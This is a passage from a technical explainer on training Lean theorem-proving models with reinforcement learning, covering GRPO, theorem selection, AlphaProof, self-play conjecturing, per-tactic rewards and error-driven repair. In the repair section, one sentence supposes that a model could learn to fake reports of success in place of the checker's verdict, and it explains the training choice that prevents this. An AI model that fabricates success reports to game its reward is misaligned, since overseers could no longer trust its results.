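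Clipping limits how far one batch of proofs can move the model. Milikic and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If a token in an accepted proof had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it, training on the batch can raise that probability to 0.60, where w reaches 1.2 and the token stops contributing to the update. For a token in a failed proof with the same starting probability, the decrease stops at 0.40. If the program makes only one update per batch, π and π_old are identical when it calculates the update, so w is 1 and clipping has no effect.

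Throughout the run, the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the supervised model, which already writes good Lean in a variety of styles. Without the penalty, many small updates could add up to a large drift. The penalty pulls the model back more strongly the further it has drifted.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to predict the expected reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves the memory this network would need but usually samples many more answers per prompt, because its advantages depend entirely on comparisons within the group.

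### Three groups of 32

If the checker accepts a fraction p of the group's proofs, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Each accepted proof then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each rejected proof has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Accepted proofs out of 32 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
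| 1 | 0.031 | 0.174 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 0 or 32 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When eight of 32 attempts succeed, each accepted proof gets three times the weight of each failed one, with the opposite sign. When only one succeeds, it gets a much larger weight, and each of the 31 failures gets very little. This helps the model learn from rare successes on hard theorems, but it reinforces an undeserved success just as strongly.

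If none or all of the 32 attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the verdicts contribute nothing to the update. Only the KL penalty affects the model, pulling it back towards the reference. Besides selecting theorems of moderate difficulty, researchers often leave such groups out of the update. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) kept sampling until they had a full batch of proofs with nonzero advantages.

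The same arithmetic penalizes correct proofs that are wrongly rejected. If a correct proof times out in a group with eight accepted proofs, its advantage is −0.58 instead of a positive number. If the model proves a theorem in all 32 attempts but one check times out, the advantage of that proof is −5.57, and the update strongly lowers the probability of a correct proof. Every token in a proof shares the same advantage, so the correct lines of a failed proof also lose probability.

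### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's settings

Xin and colleagues used groups of 32 proofs, a KL coefficient β of 0.02, a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 512. Training started from the supervised model, which also served as the reference model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a twentieth of the rate used in supervised fine-tuning. If the batch size counts proofs, each step covered 16 theorems. Every theorem was used with both of the model's prompts, one with comments in ordinary language and one without.

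These settings don't necessarily work elsewhere. Starting from the same supervised model, He and colleagues copied the published settings but had to assemble their own training theorems because DeepSeek had not released its set. Training was unstable at the published learning rate, so they reduced it to 10⁻⁶. With four GPUs, generating and checking 512 proofs for a batch of 16 theorems took about 120 seconds, and the update took another 70.

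### Expert iteration or online updates

Expert iteration, the older method of fine-tuning on accepted proofs in large rounds, is closely related to reinforcement learning. The simplest policy-gradient method increases log π(y | x) for each sampled proof in proportion to its reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, failed proofs contribute nothing, so the update is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the accepted proofs. GRPO differs mainly in that it subtracts the group's mean reward, which gives failures a negative weight, and updates the model after each batch instead of each round.

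Using failed proofs makes training less stable. Imitating accepted proofs has a natural limit, because a model can't raise a proof's probability above 1. But the log probability of a failed proof can fall without limit, and the probability it loses may go to other wrong proofs. Clipping and the KL penalty are used partly to contain this. Expert iteration also works better with slow checks, because Lean can check a round of proofs with generous time limits, and researchers can inspect the accepted proofs before training on them. However, the model keeps writing proofs with its old weights until the round ends, while an online method can build on a discovery at the next step.

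*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2026) compared expert iteration with reinforcement learning on shortening Lean proofs. One model had three rounds of expert iteration, and the other had two rounds followed by a variant of GRPO. On miniF2F proofs, a single attempt shortened the proof by 49.0% on average with expert iteration and 63.6% with reinforcement learning. With the best of 32 attempts, expert iteration did better, at 72.3% against 70.9%. On longer proofs from PutnamBench, the best of 32 attempts gave reductions of 26.3% with expert iteration and 21.1% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had improved the typical attempt but made the attempts more alike, which is a disadvantage when a checker can pick the best of many.

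Many teams, including DeepSeek's, use both. GRPO has not entirely replaced PPO, as *Seed-Prover 1.5* uses an algorithm based on VAPO, a form of PPO that keeps the second network.

### Long runs with tools

Newer provers often work as agents that call Lean several times before submitting a proof. Some attempts therefore take far longer than others, and waiting for all of them before each update would leave much of the hardware idle. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), by the Meituan LongCat Team, describes an asynchronous system for training a 560-billion-parameter model, in which one set of machines generates proofs continuously while another updates the model.

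This creates two mismatches. By the time an attempt reaches the training machines, the model may have changed several times. In addition, the two sets of machines run different software, whose calculations differ slightly, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The problem is worse in a mixture-of-experts model like this one, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, because a small numerical difference can change which ones it uses. The team therefore splits the ratio w into two factors:

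w = (π_old / μ_old) × (π / π_old),

where μ_old is the old model's probability as calculated by the software that wrote the proof. The first factor measures the difference between the two programs, and the second measures how much the model has changed since.

Their algorithm, HisPO, uses the first factor to decide which tokens to include in the update. It drops a whole attempt if the geometric mean of this factor over the attempt's tokens is too far from 1. From the remaining attempts, it drops individual tokens whose own factor is too far from 1. The geometric mean, unlike the product, doesn't move further from 1 just because an attempt is longer. If all 10,000 tokens of an attempt had a factor of 1.001, their product would be about 22,000, but their geometric mean would still be 1.001.

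The team also removed the KL penalty, because the usual way of estimating it gives a biased gradient. They added an extra upper limit on w for tokens with negative advantages, where w could otherwise grow without bound. The finished system solved 97.1% of the miniF2F test with 72 attempts per problem. Using tools and splitting proofs into lemmas also contributed to that score, so we can't tell from it how much HisPO helped.

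*MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced another algorithm, CISPO, which keeps every token in the update but caps its weight. Ordinary clipping, the paper argues, removes tokens once training has changed their probability too much, even though the model may have the most to learn from them. In CISPO, each token contributes ŵᵢₜ Aᵢ log π(yᵢₜ | x, earlier tokens), where ŵᵢₜ is the capped ratio, which the update treats as a constant. CISPO addresses a different problem from HisPO, whose masks remove tokens with unreliable probabilities. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which CISPO reached the best eventual performance among recent algorithms.

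### Proofs that the model rarely writes

A reward of 1 for any accepted proof gives the model no reason to keep several ways of proving a theorem. This was a problem in a GRPO run by He and colleagues. Training improved the success rate with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the supervised model it started from.

Their explanation starts with arithmetic. Suppose an update raises the probability of success by a fifth, about what clipping with ε = 0.2 allows. If the model already succeeds half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 is already almost 100%. If it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To improve results over many attempts, training must therefore raise the probability of correct proofs that the model rarely writes.

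For the first 800 training theorems, the researchers ranked the proofs in each group by their probability under the original model. GRPO training often raised the probability of accepted proofs that were already among the most likely, but almost never raised it for the least likely ones. The GRPO formula has no term that favors likely proofs, and the researchers attribute this bias to the way the optimizer works.

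To correct it, they reduced the reward for accepted proofs that the model was already likely to write:

rᵢ = R(x, yᵢ) × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rankᵢ)/G),

where R is Lean's verdict as 1 or 0, and the rank runs from the most probable proof in the group to the least probable. The most probable proof earns about 0.75 if Lean accepts it, and the least probable earns about 1. Failed proofs still earn 0, so writing something unusual brings no reward unless it is also correct. Making more updates on each batch also helped, because the likely proofs soon reached the clipping limit and left the later updates to the rarer ones. But each additional pass added about 70 seconds per batch, and four passes made training unstable.

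The table shows how many of 9,600 theorems each version proved at least once in 32 attempts, during a single pass through the training set. The last three versions also used a KL coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.02.

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, no updates | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 8,065 |

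The correction more than doubled the gain over the supervised model, from 153 theorems to 316, but scores with one or two attempts were slightly lower. In a separate test, the higher KL coefficient alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement.

Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. Milikic and colleagues saw the same pattern with Lean's verdicts alone, where pass@1 rose by 8.6 points while pass@32 fell by 1.5. Xin and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 at every number of attempts they tested. Measurements by He and colleagues support that result. On 200 held-out theorems, pass@128 was 83.1% for DeepSeek's supervised model and 87.5% for its reinforced model. Some of these theorems may have been in DeepSeek's training data, but the score on the miniF2F test also rose, from 49.2% to 51.2%. GRPO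 therefore doesn't always narrow what a model can prove. A model trained with the corrected recipe on a larger set of 11,000 theorems scored 88.8% and 50.6% on the same two tests, about as good as DeepSeek's reinforced model.

### Proofs that are too long

Acceptance also doesn't depend on a proof's length, so training doesn't reward a model for removing redundant steps or failed ideas that leave the proof valid. Gu and colleagues cite Seed-Prover's proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the version in ordinary language.

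The GRPO formula may add to the problem. As *DAPO* (2025) points out, it averages over the tokens within each proof before averaging over proofs, so each token in a failed 2,000-token proof is penalized only a tenth as much as each token in a failed 200-token proof. For accepted proofs, the same averaging favors short ones, so the net effect isn't obvious. The LongCat team removed this bias by dividing by a fixed maximum length instead of by each proof's own length.

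Gu and colleagues' ProofOptimizer shortens proofs that another model has found. In its reinforcement-learning version, the reward is the fraction of the original proof's length that the rewrite saves, or 0 if Lean rejects the new proof. The best results came from applying the expert-iteration version repeatedly, each time to the shortest valid proof so far. Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs shrank from an average of 334 tokens to 75, and its PutnamBench proofs from 1,468 to 811. The average reduction per proof was 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. Four Olympiad proofs by Seed-Prover became 44% to 54% shorter. A proof of one Putnam problem, showing that 22/7 − π equals a certain integral, shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76.

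Shorter proofs also help with training. Of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 ran more than 10% faster after shortening and 22 ran more than 50% faster, so fewer hit the time limit. A few became slower, usually because a short brute-force tactic had replaced a longer but more efficient argument. Fine-tuning a model on shortened proofs instead of the originals raised its miniF2F score by about 2%.

Some provers write much more wasteful proofs than others. In *LEANPOLISH*, Bourigault (2026) used a program without a neural network to delete unused steps and replace tactics with shorter ones. Applied repeatedly, it removed 27.5% of the tokens from Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs and 16.1% from its PutnamBench proofs. A single pass removed 2.6% from Seed-Prover 1.5's solutions to the 2025 Putnam exam, 1.3% from AxiomProver's, and 0.27% from a sample of human-written proofs in Mathlib. The low figures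 suggest that training on verdicts doesn't inevitably produce the obvious clutter found in Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs. The proofs with low figures may still be longer than necessary, though, because such local edits miss much of what a complete rewrite can save.

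## Choosing the theorems to train on

Reinforcement learning needs formal statements but no written proofs. At any given time, though, a model learns very little from most statements, because it proves them either every time or never. This stage of training is therefore limited by the supply of statements that the model proves only some of the time.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero avoid this problem by playing against themselves, so their opponent is always about as good as they are. Polu and colleagues pointed out that a prover has no opponent, and when a statement is too hard, nothing provides an easier one. They proposed giving the model statements at many levels of difficulty, and tested this on 5,600 inequalities. A program generated these by combining well-known results, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to a depth of between 0 and 6. With expert iteration, the model eventually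 proved six of the 800 inequalities at depth 6, although it had never been given a proof at that level. When they only sampled more proofs, without training the model between rounds, it proved none of them.

Producing the statements can also take more compute than the training itself. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind used about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day) to produce training statements for AlphaProof. The main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, and supervised fine-tuning took about 10.

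### Where statements come from

Mathlib contains more than 255,000 proofs, according to *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026). These are ideal for supervised fine-tuning, but most of them prove general theorems and lemmas, which don't look much like competition problems. When Polu and colleagues ran expert iteration on Mathlib alone, the gains on miniF2F were small at first and grew only in later rounds.

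Competition problems are closer to what the benchmarks test, but someone has to formalize them. Polu and colleagues formalized 327 exercises by hand, and their model had proved 100 of them by the end of training. They took this as a sign that the collection had too few problems at each level of difficulty.

Machine translation, or autoformalization, provides far more statements. Lean Workbook has about 89,000 after deduplication, but many of them can't be proved. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) examined 20 statements that their prover had failed to prove. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven were provable. Some of the others were unprovable because the original problem had left out an assumption. Dong and Ma estimated that even a perfect prover could prove only 39% to 69% of Lean Workbook.

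A program can also generate an unlimited supply of statements, but it needs some way to avoid ones that are trivial, false or pointless.

### Why middling success rates teach most

If a single attempt at a theorem x succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward r is p(1 − p). The gradient of p, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise p fastest, is

∇p = E[(r − p) ∇log π(y | x)],

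where the average is over the model's own proofs y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

‖∇p‖² ≤ p(1 − p) · E‖∇log π(y | x)‖².

A small step of size η along the gradient raises p by about η‖∇p‖², so the variance limits how much one step can improve the model's success on that theorem. This limit is highest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its limit is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which falls more slowly. The table shows each limit as a share of its maximum, and the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both a success and a failure, as GRPO requires.

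| Success rate p | Limit from p(1 − p) | Limit with GRPO | Chance of a mixed group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 75% | 87% | 90% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 36% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 20% | 8% |

The formula treats success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 alike, but it only accounts for progress on the theorem being trained on. When the model proves a theorem it rarely solves, the proof is more likely to contain something new that helps with other hard theorems. Most selection rules therefore lean towards harder theorems.

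### Selection rules

Xin and colleagues chose their roughly 4,500 theorems of moderate difficulty once, before reinforcement learning began. The drawback is that these theorems become easy as the model improves, so many later systems keep measuring difficulty during training.

The system in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* attempts each problem N times in every round of expert iteration and records the share of attempts that pass. The paper calls this share the difficulty, although a higher value means an easier problem. Problems with no passing attempts stay in the pool for later rounds, and those where every attempt passes in two or more successive rounds are removed. The reinforcement-learning stage uses only problems where some attempts pass and others fail.

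It makes sense to wait more than one round before judging a theorem too hard or too easy, because a few attempts give a poor estimate of its success rate. If N were 8, a theorem with a true success rate of 5% would fail every attempt in about two-thirds of rounds. One with a true rate of 90% would pass every attempt in 43% of rounds, but the chance of it doing so in two given consecutive rounds is only 19%.

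In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled eight proofs per theorem and kept the theorem only if between one and five succeeded. They also reserved their hardest competition problems for reinforcement learning, including only variants of those problems in supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still brought only modest gains, which they attribute to the model having already learned much of what it could from this data during the supervised stage.

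AlphaProof uses a scheduler, called the matchmaker, to decide which statement to attempt next. It favors statements that are new or that the system has solved on only some of its recent attempts. It lowers the priority of statements that the system has failed to prove after many attempts and those that it now proves every time. A statement that the system keeps failing to prove also gets a larger search budget when it is tried again. Kripner and Straka built an open version that also lowers the priority of any theorem with a known one-tactic proof. Their reward favors short proofs, so the system would gain nothing from more attempts at such a theorem.

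### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

Hubert and colleagues started with about a million problems in ordinary language. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned for the task, translated them into about 80 million Lean statements. The model wrote many translations of each problem to improve the odds that at least one was right. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, its first translation was correct 60% of the time, but only 33% in combinatorics.

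The team kept the wrong translations too, since each is still a definite formal statement that the prover can work on. But many of them are false, and a system that only looked for proofs would never succeed on those. The matchmaker therefore chooses at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove a statement or disprove it, which means proving its negation. For example, setting a, b and c to 0 disproves the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the opening section. A disproof provides training data just as a proof does. It also settles the statement, so the matchmaker never assigns that statement again. However, attempts to disprove true statements are wasted.

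AlphaProof's ability to disprove statements was useful at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the problems required an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, and Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each. AlphaProof quickly refuted 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third.

### Training on variants of one problem

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by searching, it can train on that problem specifically. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of different Lean statements for a single target problem. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the usual reinforcement learning on the variants and the target together. Many variants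 are easier than the target, so the copy can succeed on some of them long before it solves the target.

The table shows the results on 258 past Olympiad problems (geometry excluded) and 189 Putnam problems.

| Method and computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
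| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search, so training on variants doesn't explain all of its gain. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search gained about four points for each tenfold increase in computation. If that had continued, search alone would have reached about 56% and 53% with 500 TPU-days, two or three points below the results from training on variants. Returns from search often diminish, so the advantage of training on variants is probably larger than that, but these figures don't show how much larger. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems after two to three days of this training on each. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, which brought the total to a silver-medal score.

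### Self-play between a conjecturer and a prover

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) uses one language model both as a conjecturer, which writes new statements, and as a prover, which tries to prove them. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that these roles cooperate, unlike the two sides in a board game, because the conjecturer is rewarded for writing statements that the prover can barely prove.

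In each round, the conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. In one example, the theorem is that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but has a similar proof. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each statement in the existing collection that it hasn't yet proved.

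The program trains the conjecturer on the conjectures that meet several conditions:

- The prover succeeded at least once, but on no more than a quarter of its attempts.
- The proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received, which keeps the conjecture relevant.
- The conjecture is not among the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to their own length. This removes long, messy statements that only look difficult.

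It then weights the remaining conjectures so that their mix of topics resembles that of the statements still unproved. Otherwise the conjecturer could earn its reward by repeatedly writing the same kind of statement. The prover trains on correct proofs of statements it solves less than half the time.

Dong and Ma started from the supervised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 model and ran 48 rounds in Lean, generating 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. STP proved 28.5% of Lean Workbook. The previous best was 13.2%, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) reached with more than 20,000 CPU-days of expert iteration. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wu, Huang and colleagues used a different model and searched one tactic at a time. But Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from their own starting model with the same number of attempts, and STP did clearly better.

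A similar experiment with Isabelle shows the reason. At one point the prover made 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 succeeded, so expert iteration had almost no new proofs to train on. During the same training, the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures.

Not all the conjectures are good mathematics. One is that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1, which is needlessly weak because the remainder is 0. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) also criticizes STP because its conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and because the constantly changing data makes training unstable. Dong and Ma tried to prevent the clustering with their weighting. To deal with the instability, they trained the final model from the base model on the proofs STP had collected.

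### Splitting hard theorems into lemmas

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) makes new training theorems out of ones that are too hard. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, plans a proof and writes it in Lean as a series of intermediate claims, with `sorry` in place of each claim's proof. Each claim then becomes two new theorems. One assumes only the original theorem's hypotheses, and the other also assumes the earlier claims.

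One hard theorem can yield problems at several levels of difficulty. Suppose the theorem is that 6 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2), and the plan is to show that 2 divides the product, then that 3 divides it, and then to combine the two results. The last step is easy if the model may assume the first two results. Without them, the model has to prove the original theorem in full.

The team added these theorems to expert iteration. They also looked for problems that a 7-billion-parameter prover could not solve in one piece but could prove part by part, and joined the parts into complete proofs. They fine-tuned the large model on the few hundred examples this produced, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 256 problems per step, with 32 attempts at each. The final 671-billion-parameter model solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test with 32 attempts per problem. It is also about a hundred times the size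 of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, so we can't tell from the score how much the new theorems contributed.

Dong and Ma object that theorems derived from a collection in this way are mostly easier than the originals, so the hardest problems in the collection still limit what the model can learn. Conjectures can go beyond the collection, but STP's conjecturer learns only from those that the current prover has proved, so it can't move far ahead of the prover.

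### Overlap with the tests

Researchers have to keep test statements out of the training set, even those without proofs, because the model can find a proof during training and Lean will confirm it. In most other machine learning, a leaked test question does limited harm without its answer.

Researchers usually train on the validation half of a benchmark and reserve the test half for evaluation. Xin and colleagues, Dong and Ma, and Ren and colleagues all trained on miniF2F's validation problems. These resemble the test problems, so training on them can raise test scores even if no test problems leak into the training data. STP scored 65.0% on the miniF2F test with 3,200 attempts per problem, and 61.1% in a run that left out the validation problems of miniF2F and ProofNet. That run was also half as long, which may explain some of the difference.

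Removing exact copies of benchmark problems isn't enough, because the same problem can appear in different words or in a different formalization. Before translating their source documents, Hubert and colleagues removed any that were too similar to a benchmark problem, and they also kept all Lean code out of pretraining. The Meituan LongCat Team filters its formal statements again in every round, because its translator keeps producing new ones that could resemble a benchmark problem.

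Neither filter covers solutions in ordinary language that a model may have read in pretraining, a possibility Hubert and colleagues acknowledge. Many other teams build on models whose pretraining data is secret, and Kripner and Straka note that nobody can check these models for overlap. The most convincing safeguard is a test that didn't exist during training. DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the release of the 2024 Olympiad problems, then trained it further on the problems themselves and on variants of them. This is a legitimate way to solve the problems, but the result reflects that extra training as well as what the system had learned beforehand.

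As another check, Leang and colleagues had a model rewrite the miniF2F test problems as simpler, more general or reformulated versions. Every prover they tested scored lower on these. The provers may have memorised the originals, but a more general theorem may also be harder to prove, and a careless rewrite may be false.

### What a bad mix does to the reward curve

During training, researchers usually plot the average reward, which is the share of attempts that Lean accepts. If the theorems are too hard, the curve stays near zero and the model learns from only a handful of lucky proofs. The curve starts high and soon levels off near 1 when the theorems are too easy, but the model's score on other problems barely improves.

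A mixture of theorems that are too easy and too hard is harder to spot. Suppose the model proves half the theorems 90% of the time and the other half never. The average reward is 0.45, the same as if it proved every theorem 45% of the time. But the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of proving a theorem, is 0.045 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second, so the first set provides less than a fifth as much learning signal. Its average reward will also level off at 0.5, which might be mistaken for a limit of the model although the training set causes it.

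Selecting theorems during training makes the average reward even less informative. Under Leang and colleagues' rule, the average over the theorems they keep always lies between 0.125 and 0.625, however good the model becomes. In STP, the conjectures get harder as the prover improves, so a flat reward curve can mean steady progress. More useful measures are the number of groups that fail completely, the number that succeed completely, and the model's scores on regular tests with a fixed set of problems outside the training data. Hubert and colleagues tracked such scores for AlphaProof, along with how many training statements it had proved, disproved or left undecided. The undecided share fell steadily while the scores on the outside problems rose.

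## Using more of the checker's output than the final verdict

However well researchers choose the theorems, each attempt earns only a 1 or a 0, so a 200-line proof with one bad step gets the same reward as 200 lines of nonsense. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem. If another attempt at the same theorem succeeds, GRPO lowers the probability of the 199 good lines along with the bad one, and if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the good lines.

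Besides the verdict, Lean's output includes the position and text of each error and the goals before and after each tactic. Some researchers turn this information into extra rewards, some show it to the model, and others use Lean to check parts of a proof separately.

### Credit for each tactic

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, scored individual tactics. Their program splits an attempt into tactics and finds the first one that causes an error. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The later tactics also get the lower score because the model wrote them to continue a proof that had already gone wrong.

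The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. This token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `intro`, which largely determines what the step does. At the first token of tactic j in proof i, the advantage is therefore

A = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) + (sⱼ − mean(r)),

where r stands for the verdicts in the group and sⱼ is the tactic's score. The remaining tokens keep only the first term. Kim and Yun sampled four attempts per theorem, which gives the following values.

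| Token | Lean accepts one attempt of four | Lean accepts none |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof, first token of a tactic | +2.48 | – |
| Accepted proof, other tokens | +1.73 | – |
| Failed proof, first token of a tactic before the error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| Failed proof, first token of a tactic at or after the error | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| Failed proof, other tokens | −0.58 | 0 |

A group in which every attempt fails now contributes to the update. But the update penalizes sound steps in failed proofs only slightly less than faulty ones, and when another attempt in the group succeeds, the update penalizes the first tokens of those sound steps more than plain GRPO would.

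One failed proof in the paper shows the limits of this rule. The theorem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The only such functions are f(z) = 0 and f(z) = 2z + c for a constant c. The model split the theorem into its two directions, assumed the equation, and wrote out nine special cases, such as a = 0 and b = 1. It simplified these with two automatic tactics and then called `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on integers. The goal still involved an unknown function and a choice between alternatives, which `omega` can't deal with, so Lean reported an error.

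The call to `omega` was the 15th tactic, so the 14 before it scored −0.05. It scored −0.1, and so did the rest of the proof, even though the rest dealt with a separate goal, the other direction. The real mistake came much earlier, when the model chose a plan that nine special cases could not complete. Those earlier steps were logically correct, so Lean reported no error in them. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their method misses unproductive steps like these.

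The experiments used two provers, each trained on 10,000 theorems from the STP data. The method scored 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than GRPO on verdicts alone in seven of eight comparisons, and the same in the eighth, the STP prover with 64 attempts per problem on ProofNet. These gains are small, since one point on the miniF2F test is only two or three problems, but the method adds almost no computation because Lean has to run anyway.

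It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing where a proof failed. In one experiment, Kim and Yun discarded that information by giving every tactic in a failed proof the same score of −0.1. With 32 attempts, the STP prover still reached 57.7% on miniF2F, compared with 57.1% for the full method and 55.7% for verdicts alone. On ProofNet, equal scores did about a point worse than the full method. Much of the miniF2F gain may therefore come from the extra weight on tactic names, or from the groups in which every attempt fails.

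Ji and colleagues tried other measures of proof quality, but added them only to the rewards of accepted proofs, so they could not help with near misses. One measured progress by the number of open goals, scoring each tactic 1 − (goals after)/(goals before), or 0 if the number rose. In the theorem `both` from the opening section, `apply And.intro` turns one goal into two and scores 0, although the proof depends on it. The next tactic scores 0.5 and the last scores 1. Adding this measure lowered the miniF2F score from 68.4% to 67.2%. A bonus for powerful automatic tactics also lowered the score slightly, while a term based on the number of tactics raised it to 69.2%, a gain of two problems.

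### Reading the errors and trying again

Lean's messages can also help the model within a single attempt. Ji and colleagues trained provers to submit drafts to Lean and revise them in response. The reward still depends on Lean's verdict, apart from a small bonus for following the format.

In one example, the theorem is that xy is irrational if x is irrational and y is a nonzero rational number. Mathlib has a lemma for this, which requires a proof that y ≠ 0. The model's first draft converted this hypothesis into a statement about y as a real number, but the lemma requires one about y as a rational number. Lean's error message gave both types. The model then used the original hypothesis, and Lean accepted the second draft. Without the error message, the attempt would have counted as a failure, although its mathematics was right.

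This training seems to have improved the model's repairs but not its first drafts. With 32 attempts per problem, the first drafts of the trained Kimina model solved 64.7% of the miniF2F test, slightly less than the 65.5% it reached after plain reinforcement learning. One round of repair raised this to 68.4%, and three rounds to 69.2%. The original Kimina model solved 67.2% with 128 attempts, so reading the errors was more useful than sampling many more proofs. For the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the first round of repair added 1.2 points and later rounds added nothing.

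Ji and colleagues excluded Lean's messages from the loss in reinforcement learning, as they had in supervised fine-tuning. They did this to keep training stable, but it also follows from the mathematics. Suppose an attempt consists of a draft y₁, a message o from Lean, and a second draft y₂. Its probability is

P = π(y₁ | x) · P_Lean(o | x, y₁) · π(y₂ | x, y₁, o).

The update uses the gradient of log P with respect to the model's parameters. The middle factor depends only on Lean, so its gradient is zero and only the tokens of the two drafts contribute. If the program counted Lean's message as the model's output, each successful repair would make the model more likely to write error messages. The model could also learn to write reports of success instead of waiting for Lean's.

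Repair also makes some attempts much longer than others. When Ji and colleagues averaged the loss within each attempt before averaging across attempts, as GRPO does, each token in a long attempt counted for less and training collapsed. Giving every token the same weight prevented the collapse.

Examples of repair are fairly easy to produce. Gupta, Limperg and Ghai, in *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, convert existing proofs into sequences of partial proofs and Lean's responses, and add examples of recovery from errors. *Compile to Compress* reports that many failed proofs produce similar errors, so a model can learn corrections that work for more than one theorem. A program can also use the location of an error directly. APOLLO, a system surveyed in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), finds the failing part of a proof and repairs only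 that part.

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, published in July 2026, describes two training environments built on this idea. In the multi-turn environment, the model must prove or disprove a given statement. It submits a proof, reads Lean's response and revises, until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

In the code-agent environment, the model works much as a programmer does. It edits files, runs commands, and gets information about goals, errors and types from Lean's language server, the program that supplies such information to code editors. It may have to complete unfinished proofs in an existing project or add lemmas that the project lacks. When the record of its work grows too long, the system condenses it and the model continues. After the model finishes, a separate program checks the results against a list of target theorems. The trained model can work this way for a long time. One of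 its proofs, about a data structure called an AVL tree, took 2.7 million tokens and 22 rounds of condensing.

### Sketches and lemmas

Long proofs can also be too much for one attempt, with or without repair. Suppose a model gets each line right with 95% probability, independently of the others. It would need about 29,000 attempts on average to complete a 200-line proof. If the same proof consisted of 20 lemmas of ten lines each, the model would need only about 33 short attempts on average, fewer than two per lemma. This assumes somebody has already found the right lemmas, which is often the hard part.

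A sketch states the lemmas and proves the theorem from them. For the divisibility theorem in the previous section, it could look like this:

```
theorem two_dvd (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
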